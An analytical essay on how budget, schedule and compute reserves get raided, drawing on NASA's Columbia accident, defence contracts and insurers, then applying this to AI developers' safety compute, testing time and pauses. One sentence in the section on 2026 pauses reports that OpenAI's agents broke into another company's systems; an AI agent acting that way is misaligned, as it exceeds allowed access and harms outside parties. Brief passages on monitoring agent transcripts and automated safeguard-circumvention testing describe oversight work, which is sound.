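Some reserves are spent without anyone deciding to draw on them. Just as work expands to fill a padded schedule, spending expands to fill a padded budget. Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards (2004) call this principle "Money Allocated Is Money Spent" in *Incorporating psychological influences in probabilistic cost analysis*. A team that could finish under budget finds a use for the remaining money, but the project has to cover the excess when a team goes over.

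Suppose nine teams each get four weeks for a task that is equally likely to need two weeks or six. If the quick teams hand back their spare time, the average task uses four weeks and the project uses 36. If they keep it, each task uses either four weeks or six, so the average is five and the project uses 45. In general, when teams keep their spare time, a task uses the time it was given or the time it needs, whichever is larger.

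Kujawski (2007), in *Dynamic Cost-contingency Management*, simulated a hypothetical engineering project with nine parts and compared several ways of dividing its budget.

| Budget given to each part | Median project cost | Cost at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any savings are returned | $7.35 million | $8.63 million |
| Its median estimate, savings kept | $7.69 million | $8.77 million |
| Its average estimate, savings kept | $8.07 million | $8.99 million |
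| Its 75% level, savings kept | $8.61 million | $9.33 million |

Larger budgets for the parts make the whole project more expensive. A contractor that bid $7.35 million and then budgeted each of the nine parts at its average estimate could not finish within the bid, because those budgets alone would total $7.67 million.

The simulation assumes that teams never return savings, so it shows how much this behaviour would cost, not how common it is. But Kujawski cites a 1990s study by the aerospace company Lockheed Missiles and Space that listed neglect of the principle among the major causes of the company's high costs and overruns. The assumption also seems plausible for compute. A research team with spare chips can nearly always think of another experiment, so a fault reserve divided among research teams would probably be used for experiments within weeks.

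### Why prevention loses out

Like maintenance, training and other preventive work, a reserve also has the problem that its success leaves nothing to see. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark an engineer at a car company made to the two management researchers. It draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why companies keep cutting such work.

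The process usually begins when output falls short of a target and managers press people to work harder. Overtime helps until people run out of hours. They then skip maintenance, documentation or training to free time. Output rises at once, while machines and software take months to deteriorate. Breakdowns then become more frequent, output falls again, and repairs leave even less time for prevention. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap, where capability means how well the process works.

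Whether a small cut leads to collapse depends on how much extra work it creates. Suppose a team has 40 staff-weeks each month and normally spends half on emergencies and half on prevention. In March, a launch takes 4 staff-weeks away from prevention. If each staff-week of skipped prevention creates half a staff-week of emergencies the next month, the shortfall shrinks from 4 to 2 to 1 and the team recovers. If each skipped week creates one and a half, the shortfall grows.

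| Month | Emergencies | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 16 |
| April | 26 | 14 |
| May | 29 | 11 |
| June | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| July | 40 | 0 |

By July the team does nothing but respond to emergencies, although the launch took only four staff-weeks. A reserve of six staff-weeks, available in April, would have returned prevention to normal and avoided the later losses. A raid can therefore lead to losses far larger than the amount taken. *Why Good Projects Go Bad* (Ford, Taylor and Johnson, 2005) uses a similar model to show how a single development project can pass a tipping point, after which rework overwhelms progress.

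Managers often misread the first part of this process. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers demand more output and get the equivalent of six extra hours per person each week, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped improvement work. They cannot tell the two sources apart, so they credit pressure with three times its real effect and apply more of it later. Companies also tend to promote the people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

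Workers add to the problem by hiding bad news. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each overstated progress, hoping that someone else's defects would be discovered first. A manager who heard only good reports at such meetings might release a reserve in good faith, weeks before the engineers admitted they needed it.

The best numbers come from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it was spending 10 to 30% more on maintenance than industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. Some plants then adopted a planned maintenance programme. By the end of 1993 their direct maintenance costs had fallen by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants without the programme had risen by 7%. One member of the team predicted that managers would take people away as soon as the problems declined.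 Company-wide cost cutting later took people away in much the same way, and limited the programme's expansion.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted a similar programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. A manager under pressure to cut costs might well have ended the programme after those six months.

This evidence explains how other work displaces prevention better than it shows how often this happens. Du Pont did not assign plants to the programme at random, and those that adopted it may have had better managers. The theory grew largely out of work inside individual companies. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, by the same two researchers, is a study of one firm's attempt to improve two processes. Prevention is also closely similar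 to a reserve but not the same. Maintenance has a schedule and people assigned to it, while a fault reserve has neither, which probably makes it easier to divert to other work.

### A fixed date and a shrinking margin

A fixed launch date can make spending the reserve look sensible even when the expected loss is greater than the gain. Suppose a launch is running four weeks late and the developer has four weeks in reserve, so spending them would save the launch date. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance of a major fault later in the year, and that facing it without the reserve would add 20 weeks of delay. Spending the reserve then saves 4 weeks but loses 5 on average. The manager who spends it will still look right three times out of four, and a run of launches with no major fault afterward will make the reserve look unnecessary.

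The most detailed public account of how a deadline reduced a schedule margin concerns the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers the schedule NASA was trying to keep in much of one chapter.

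In 2001 NASA was trying to restore its credibility with the White House and Congress after the International Space Station had gone over budget and fallen behind schedule. The agency planned to launch Node 2, a section of the station, on 19 February 2004. By all accounts the date was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could move it if they had to. Then technical faults grounded the shuttle fleet, Russian flights were delayed and a supplier ran late. By late summer 2002, NASA had to fly 10 missions in less than 16 months to keep the date.

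The original margin seems to have been used up by the kind of delay it was meant to absorb. The trouble came when NASA kept the date and tried to rebuild the margin. Managers reduced structural inspections, cut back some tests, ran more tasks in parallel and asked staff to work through the winter holidays. They also counted eight more days of margin for each of two missions by assuming a third shift of workers, who would not be available until March 2003. By December 2002 the schedule had no margin left, and programme managers still expected Node 2 to be one to two months late.

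An AI developer could do the same by cutting two weeks from red-teaming to refill its schedule reserve. The reserve would be full again, but the developer would be more likely to need it.

NASA's response to an earlier flight links the schedule to the accident. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the same part of another shuttle's tank and hit a booster rocket. NASA had classed every earlier loss of this kind that it knew of as an anomaly, which engineers had to resolve or show to be safe before the next launch. This time managers asked only for a study of the cause, due on 5 December, after the next planned launch. They then postponed the due date until after Columbia's flight. NASA flew two more missions without the study's results, the second of which was Columbia's.

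The Board concluded that the commitment to the Node 2 date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. The history of the foam justifies this cautious wording. Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight in 1981. In 1992, NASA accepted such damage as a flight risk and launched a mission with an earlier foam anomaly still open. All of this happened long before anyone chose the Node 2 date, so schedule pressure may have worsened NASA's habit of accepting foam damage but did not create it.

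The foam was also a known hazard, documented in photographs and damage reports, and engineers were assigned to it. If a launch date could take priority over a known hazard, a reserve for hazards that nobody has identified would be even harder to protect.

Senior NASA managers told the Board that the pressure did not exist, but staff described a good deal of it, and the Board found that the weight of evidence supported the staff. According to *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003), the Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every manager was on one side and every worker on the other. A survey of managers would therefore be a poor way to find out how often deadlines eat into reserves.

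About three years after the accident, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described the agency as again under pressure, this time to finish the space station by 2010. NASA had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before finishing tests on it, though managers insisted that they would delay the launch if the tests required it.

### Management reserve on defence contracts

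Columbia is one case, and people studied it because it ended in disaster. Ordinary projects look different. In *An Analysis of Management Reserve Budget on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, Christensen and Templin (2000) used a Pentagon database to see how much management reserve contractors still held at each stage of their work between 1975 and 1998.

| Share of work complete | Contracts | Median reserve, as share of total budget |
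|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 280 | 2.8% |
| 25–50% | 332 | 3.4% |
| 50–75% | 369 | 2.6% |
| 75–100% | 382 | 2.0% |

The median reserve rose slightly over the first half of the work, when it should have fallen sharply if contractors routinely spent their reserves early. Contracts in their last quarter still held about 70% of the starting figure, and the reserve grew relative to the work left to do. At the midpoint of the first quarter, a reserve of 2.8% of the total budget covers the remaining 87.5% of the work, or about 3 cents for each dollar of remaining work. At the midpoint of the last quarter, 2.0% covers 12.5%, or 16 cents for each dollar. That looks more like hoarding than early spending, although late work such as final testing can bring the most expensive surprises.

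Other parts of the data are less reassuring. About a tenth of contracts had no reserve at any given stage, and nine of the 14 that were more than 95% complete had nothing left. The money may have gone to real problems, or the remainder may have been spent because the contract was ending. The database does not record what it bought. The medians also come from different groups of contracts, since some started reporting late and others stopped early.

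Reserves were also small from the start. In the first quarter, three-quarters of contracts had reserves of 6.5% or less, against the customary 5 to 10%. Development contracts, which should bring more surprises than production contracts, did not have significantly larger reserves. Air Force contracts had a median reserve of 4.5% in the first quarter and Navy contracts 1.2%, a gap Christensen and Templin could not explain. On many of these contracts, a reserve that ran out may have been too small to begin with.

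Contractors also hold back management reserve for reasons unrelated to surprises. For *An Analysis of the Purpose and Development of Management Reserve* (1995), Gould reviewed contractors' procedures and interviewed people with experience of them. According to Christensen and Templin, Gould found that the programme manager usually withholds the reserve from the approved budget. The literature they review describes this partly as a way to press teams to work with less. A team may therefore receive money from the reserve because it won an argument about its budget, even though nothing went wrong.

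Most experiments on contingency so far have been computer simulations. David Ford's *Achieving Multiple Project Objectives through Contingency Management* built a simulation from the practices of real estate project managers. In it, an aggressive strategy for managing contingency was more robust than a passive one but performed worse. The result suggests that a manager who draws on contingency may be making a reasonable trade-off among cost, schedule and quality, but a simulation cannot show how often real managers draw on it too heavily.

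### Insurers that set aside too little

Insurers can weaken a reserve by lowering their estimate of what they owe, so they rarely need to take money out. The lower estimate raises their reported profit and makes them look stronger. American insurers must publish later revisions of their estimates, so researchers can compare them with the first figure. In 2006, for example, Nationwide put its losses for that year at $7.07 billion. By 2011 it had revised the figure to $6.92 billion, so the first estimate was about 2% too high.

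Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, found that managers of financially weak insurers biased their claim reserve estimates downward relative to other insurers, after allowing for outside economic factors. Lower estimates can tempt these managers because they make an insurer look stronger, and claim reserves made up 44% of the average insurer's liabilities in the sample. If an insurer with that share has $100 million of liabilities and $25 million of capital, cutting its claim estimates by 5% removes $2.2 million of liabilities and, before tax, makes its capital look almost 9% larger.

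*Discretionary Accounting for Loss Reserves in the Korean Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* found that weak Korean insurers also tended to understate their reserves in fiscal years 1993 to 1995, judged by how claims had developed two years later. Eastman (2017), in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, found that American insurers whose financial strength ratings were below their targets managed reserves in ways that raised their income, but found no sign of this among insurers at or above their targets.

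A low estimate can still be an honest mistake. In *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012), Martin Grace and Tyler Leverty examined several suspected motives together, using two definitions of reserve error. They found strong evidence that weak insurers under-reserve more than others, but doubted that the insurers did it to avoid the attention of solvency regulators. Many earlier conclusions depended on the definition of error and the narrow setting in which researchers had tested them.

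Cause and effect could also run the other way, because an insurer that honestly underestimates its claims will charge too little for its policies and may become weak as a result. The finding is only "relative to other insurers", so weak insurers could set aside more than they need and still be less cautious than strong ones.

An AI developer short of money or behind its rivals would be similarly tempted to underestimate how many faults remained. Lowering the forecast from six major faults to three would free chips for a launch without anyone formally drawing on the reserve. Claims eventually expose an insurer's underestimate, but a developer doesn't have to publish its forecast or the outcome. The insurance studies concern financial weakness, not deadlines, so they support only the broader point that organisations under strain tend to hold smaller reserves.

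### Padding, hoarding and reserves that are too large

Managers also have reasons to hold too much in reserve. Christensen and Templin cite research suggesting that most businesses have slack in their budgets, that managers benefit from creating it and that it is nearly impossible to prevent. In one study they describe, most of the 54 profit-centre managers at 12 corporations preferred budgets they could achieve 80 to 90% of the time. Experiments on budget negotiation also find that people pad their requests, though less than economic theory predicts.

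Padding makes honest reserves harder to defend. Suppose two teams each need 8 weeks. One asks for 12, expecting its director to cut a third, and gets 8. The other asks for 8 and gets 5.3 after the same cut. The honest team will probably run out early, and in the log its shortage will look like bad luck or poor estimation. It then has a strong incentive to ask for 12 the next year.

Insurers over-reserve too, partly to defer tax. Setting aside more for claims reduces this year's taxable profit, and the insurer pays the tax later, when the extra money turns out to be unnecessary. At a tax rate of 21%, a fully deductible excess of $100 million would postpone $21 million of tax. If the insurer earned 4% a year on that $21 million for five years, the delay would be worth about $3.7 million in today's money. Grace and Leverty found that insurers raised reserves for tax purposes and to counter regulators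 who held down their prices.

*Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* (2014), a dissertation on American insurers, notes that earlier research gives little support to the idea that insurers keep their profits steady by reserving too much in good years and too little in bad ones. It also notes a weakness in the usual measures, which rely on information that managers did not have when they set the reserve.

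A finance director who takes chips away from a fault reserve may be taking chips the team never needed, if the team padded its request. The director cannot tell from the size of the reserve alone, and once padding has become routine, neither can the team's own manager.

### How common raids are, and whether deadlines cause them

None of these studies counts raids, so any rate would be a guess. The defence contracts are the closest to a representative sample, and they suggest that reserves held by a programme manager usually last into the final quarter of the work. Kujawski's argument suggests that money already given to teams usually does not last that long. Together, these imply that how often reserves are raided depends a good deal on who holds them.

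The defence figures are a doubtful guide for AI for two reasons. A contractor that spends its management reserve early has to explain later overruns to a government customer that receives regular cost reports, and AI developers generally have no such customer. Chips are also more tempting to take than money because other teams can use them immediately. AI developers would therefore probably raid their reserves more often than defence contractors do, though nobody has the records to confirm it. The best-known complaint in the industry, that OpenAI withheld compute it had promised to its Superalignment team, is about a research budget, not a reserve for unidentified problems.

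The evidence that deadlines cause raids on reserves consists of a plausible mechanism, what workers told investigators and researchers, and one accident examined in unusual depth. It doesn't include a comparison of similar projects with and without a fixed date. Du Pont's comparison is the closest, but it shows what happens when plants add prevention, not when managers relax a deadline. Deadlines probably contribute, but it would be hard to defend a number for how much.

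A developer could test this with its own log. Suppose the four weeks before each of three launches make up about a quarter of the year, and six of that year's ten withdrawals fall within them. If withdrawals were equally likely at any time, six or more would fall in those weeks only about 2% of the time. But testing also intensifies before a launch and finds real faults, so the developer would have to check what each of the six withdrawals paid for before blaming the deadline.

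## What AI developers have pledged and spent on safety

No AI developer has published a record of how it managed a reserve for unidentified alignment problems. The closest evidence is how developers have handled the chips, staff and testing time they promised to safety work in general.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and had four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

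OpenAI's pledge was a budget for research it could already describe, not a reserve. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Its plans included using AI to help evaluate other AI, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI expected to add new research areas as it learned more, but didn't mention setting aside any compute for them.

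The 20% pledge was also hard to measure. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody had explained how to count it (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute in the fourth year.

The pledge covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink relative to the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate from July 2023, the pledge would have come to the following shares of the total.

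| Reading of the pledge | July 2023 | May 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute in each year | 20% | 8.0% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 compute in each year | 5% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The real shares probably fell faster, because a dollar also buys more computing each year. The New Yorker valued the pledged compute at potentially more than $1 billion. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

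### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other jobs. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. The team's chips came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter.

Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. This was the nearest thing to a reserve in Kahn's account because it was not allocated in the quarterly budget. But the sources said that senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, and that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Most of them thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman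 returned within days. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than 100 people, according to Mother Jones (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes its passage on the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Members of the team believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

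The reported 1 to 2% is a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time, while the promised 20% is a share of its 2023 compute, so the shortfall is less damning than it looks. Spread evenly over four years, the pledge comes to 5% of the 2023 compute a year, which would have been only about 2% of the total by May 2024. The reported share would still have been too low for most of the team's life, when the total was smaller. It fits the pledge only if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later in the four-year period, which ends in July 2027.

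In a letter to a group of US senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI said that it was upholding its pledge, that it had committed the compute to "AI safety over a multi-year period", and that the compute had always been meant for safety work across the company. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Under the letter's wording, OpenAI could count that existing work towards the 20%, and perhaps even the monitoring it added in August 2026. It doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it met either version of the pledge.

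The announcement and the letter show what OpenAI promised and how its description changed. Leike, who joined Anthropic soon after leaving, is the main named witness to the shortage. When he resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The accounts of refused requests and the 1 to 2% figure come from unnamed people. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but their anonymity makes their accounts harder to check. Some may also have spoken to both publications, so the second report only partly confirms the first.

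OpenAI probably fell well short of what most readers in 2023 thought it had promised, though the wording is too vague to prove a breach. The company seems never to have set the computing chips aside, so the problem was an unclear promise rather than a reserve diverted to other uses.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published a much clearer figure, though for only one week. Safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers track how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

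The total covers only research and development, so it excludes the chips that serve customers. Anthropic also left two things out of the safety figure: work that improves both safety and capability, and the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. It therefore considers 6% a conservative estimate.

Reports disagree about what another of Anthropic's figures measures. IT之家 reports that safety made up about 12% of the research done by AI, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says that AI-driven work used 12% of all research compute.

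Anthropic also warned that safety's share of compute does not measure total effort, since safety research often needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Suppose a developer spends 80% of its research budget on compute and 20% on staff. If safety work uses 6% of the compute and half of the staff, it accounts for 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50% = 14.8% of the budget.

Measuring safety's share of compute over a single week can also mislead. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100 and one large training run uses 40. When the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, the total falls to 60 and safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, although nobody has done more safety work.

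Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, according to You. Assuming half of that went to research, 6% of the research spending would be about $300 million. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute for all purposes.

None of this shows whether Anthropic holds a reserve, because the 6% counts compute that safety researchers were already using. Chips held in reserve for a new alignment problem would not have counted as safety research if they sat idle, and would have counted as capability research if Anthropic had lent them to capability researchers in the meantime.

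Still, Anthropic's 6% figure comes with dates, a defined total and a list of exclusions, which OpenAI's pledge lacked. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*) and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. But it reported the 6% as a measurement and did not promise to maintain it.

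### The call for one-third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend a far higher share, at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets, on making AI safe and its use ethical. They described this as comparable to what those organisations spend on capabilities.

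The one-third figure rests on a judgement about balance. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that safety was badly neglected, citing an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned it. They did not estimate how many problems remained or what fixing them would cost, so a developer cannot use the one-third figure to size a reserve.

A round number has some merit as a target when nobody can calculate the right one. It is easy to remember, and if current spending is far too low, even a somewhat wrong target would move it in the right direction. But companies could meet the target by relabelling existing work. Making models follow instructions reliably improves safety and also helps sell products, so a developer that counted all such work might reach one-third without changing anything. Anthropic excluded such work from its 6%.

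The benefit of a larger share also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In Gan's model of compute allocation, described earlier, safety research starts with 5% of all compute and capability research with 50%. Raising safety to one-third of research compute would give it 18.3% of the total. The rate of learning would then be:

½ + ½ × √(18.3% / 5%) = 1.46

Making the safety share nearly four times as large would speed up learning by only 46%. That could still be worth the money if the danger is great. The 46% figure depends on Gan's formula, which is an assumption.

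Like the Superalignment pledge, the one-third would pay for research into problems that people can already describe. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues included failures that researchers had so far only predicted in theory or seen in the laboratory. A developer can start work on those now, whereas a reserve for unidentified problems has to stay available until someone finds one.

### Shorter tests before release

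Developers also devote time as well as compute to safety, and the amount has varied between releases. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, staff completed the tests for catastrophic risks in only about a week, according to a Washington Post report that July. One employee told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

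In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess some models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. The tester and OpenAI may both be right, because automation speeds up existing tests, but finding a problem nobody has thought of can depend on people having time to explore.

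The newspaper also reported concern that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were essentially the same. But even a small late change can matter, as OpenAI found two weeks later when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

OpenAI's record since then is mixed. METR had three weeks with o3 before the model's release in April 2025. That was longer than the periods some of the newspaper's sources described, but still short for studying an unfamiliar system. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety concerns. Nobody can establish a trend from such cases, because developers don't routinely publish how many days they spent testing the final version of each model.

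The GPT-4o launch comes closest to a raid on a reserve. If OpenAI shortened a planned test to meet the launch date, it gave up time meant for finding faults, much as NASA did to protect its schedule before the Columbia accident. But the public accounts do not establish that a longer test was ever planned. OpenAI may have planned for one week from the start, in which case the plan was poor but no reserve was raided. Either way, a shorter test leaves more faults to surface after release, which makes a reserve more necessary.

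### Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. The policy set no limit on how long a stop could last, so in principle it could have delayed development indefinitely. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. TIME reported that under the new policy, the company would consider delaying development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

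Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped to make such rules apply to all developers, and some of the protections needed for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors pressed ahead.

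Critics can reply that a commitment to stop matters most when rivals are close behind, which is when Anthropic now thinks it makes least sense to stop while others continue. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic replaced part of the old policy with public goals that have target dates. One goal from February 2026, described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal system that would find ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with several months of bounty results. The goal concerns a known danger and Anthropic judged its own success, but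 unlike the 20% pledge, the goal specified in advance what would count as meeting it.

Anthropic's February revision was a defensible change of plan, mainly because the company announced and explained it, but it was a real loss for anyone who had relied on the promise to stop. The revision did little to weaken protection against unidentified problems, at least on paper, because the old commitment applied to dangers that Anthropic had listed in advance.

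### How many people work on safety

None of the largest developers seems to publish a regular count of its safety staff. The Superalignment team's 25 or so members would have been about 3% of the roughly 770 people OpenAI employed in November 2023, and a smaller share by the time the team closed. According to AIwire, Leike said in 2023 that most of the previous alignment team had joined, so some members were already doing this work.

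In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that year, told Fortune that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. His estimate may leave out people who continued similar work under another title.

A headcount would be a poor measure of the staff reserve, because a team of 100 with full schedules has nobody free to work on a new fault. The share of flagged work that people review is somewhat more informative. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people, or about one in 2,000. The automated checks may be filtering out harmless cases well, or Anthropic may have too few people to read more. Having reviewers read a random sample of the other flagged transcripts would help show which explanation is right.

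### Time found after an incident

The pauses of 2026 are the strongest evidence that developers can manage without reserving calendar time. OpenAI's two pauses took at least 21 days, or about 6% of a year, and it seems not to have reserved any of that time. It also moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic also found several weeks, about five months after it dropped its commitment to stop.

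These cases differ from the Superalignment team's experience. Its researchers asked for chips to prepare for a danger that had not yet appeared, and by most accounts managers turned them down. In 2026 the danger had appeared, outsiders knew about it, and managers stopped some of their most valuable work. Companies may therefore commit resources more readily after an incident than in response to a forecast. The comparison is loose because OpenAI was much larger by 2026 and faced far more scrutiny.

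Stopping after an incident also comes too late to prevent it. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems before the August pause. The public record omits any faults for which a developer considered stopping but didn't, so nobody can calculate how often developers find the time they need.

Stopping may have been easier this time than it will be in future. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the same summer, so neither gave the other a chance to pull ahead. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that both are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars and face pressure to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. A developer that privately found a serious fault a month before its share sale, with its main rival still training, would have much stronger reasons to continue.

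## Rules that keep a reserve available

Nobody has tested rules for protecting an AI developer's fault reserve, but NASA and American insurance regulators have protected other kinds of reserve for decades. Their rules make several ways of raiding a reserve harder.

### Holding the reserve above the project

When NASA began budgeting by probability in 2006, it assumed that savings from projects that finished under budget would go to projects that overran. Bitten and Hunt (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting*, explain that this was optimistic because managers tend to spend the money they are given, as Kujawski also argued.

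NASA now budgets a project at the 70% joint confidence level but gives the project manager only enough for 50%. Headquarters keeps the difference and can spend it on whichever project overruns. If a project needed $700 million for 50% confidence and $800 million for 70%, the manager would control $700 million and would have to ask headquarters for any of the other $100 million.

Bitten and Hunt simulated a portfolio of 25 missions. When every mission was budgeted at NASA's old 20% confidence level, costs grew by 47%, compared with 11% at the 70% level. Most of that difference probably comes from the larger starting budgets. They also kept the total budget at the 70% level and varied the share given to the manager. Most results were best when the manager received enough for 40 to 50% confidence. But the smaller the manager's share, the more often missions overran by enough that NASA would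 have to notify Congress.

The best split in the simulation also depended on the portfolio. For identical missions, it was a 55% budget with 40% for the manager. For a single large mission, the project got everything, because no other project could use the money. A developer that trains one very large model at a time resembles the single mission, so it would gain little from pooling. Outside custody would still stop the model's manager from spending the reserve on extra features.

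Giving control of the reserve to someone above the project does not stop senior managers from diverting it to other uses. At OpenAI, senior managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips, according to Kahn's sources.

### Releasing it only as the risk passes

A release rule protects against giving the reserve back too early. NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025) lets a programme back a project's reserve with money planned for other work, if the programme could redirect that money. Money tied up in fixed-price contracts may not qualify. If the other work later needs its own reserve, the programme must prove that it is not counting the same money twice, for example by showing that the original project no longer needs the money or that other funds have replaced it. NASA's finance office withholds its agreement until it has that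 proof.

The same rule would suit chips that a developer lends out and can recall. If the developer promises the same chips to the reserves of two models, and one underlying fault affects both models, it can use those chips for only one of the repairs.

How fast a developer can safely release a reserve depends on how many problems it still expects. In the hypothetical budget, the developer expects three major problems, arriving at a steady rate over the year, and a reserve for five gives 92% confidence of covering them all. The table shows how many problems the reserve needs to cover at each date to keep that confidence at 90% or more, and how many it would cover if the developer cut it in proportion to the time left.

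| Start of | Major problems still expected | Cover needed for 90% confidence | Cover after a proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| April | 2.25 | 4 | 3.75 |
| July | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| October | 0.75 | 2 | 1.25 |

The proportional cut releases too much of the reserve, though it looks fair. By October it leaves full cover for only one more problem, which gives 83% confidence that the reserve will be enough. The schedule also has to stop if the developer releases a new model in the meantime, because the expected number of problems rises again.

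The case for a release rule rests on this kind of arithmetic and on NASA's practice, but NASA doesn't appear to have published any measurement of how much early release its rule prevents.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes in public

A manager can get around both rules by lowering the forecast, since a smaller forecast justifies a smaller reserve. American insurers face a check on this in Schedule P, part of the annual statement they file with regulators. It compares what they reserved for each past year's claims with what they now expect those claims to cost.

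Weiss Ratings' *Glossary* defines one-year reserve development as the percentage change in an insurer's estimate since the previous year. A positive figure means the insurer set aside too little. Weiss treats repeated positive figures as a bad sign.

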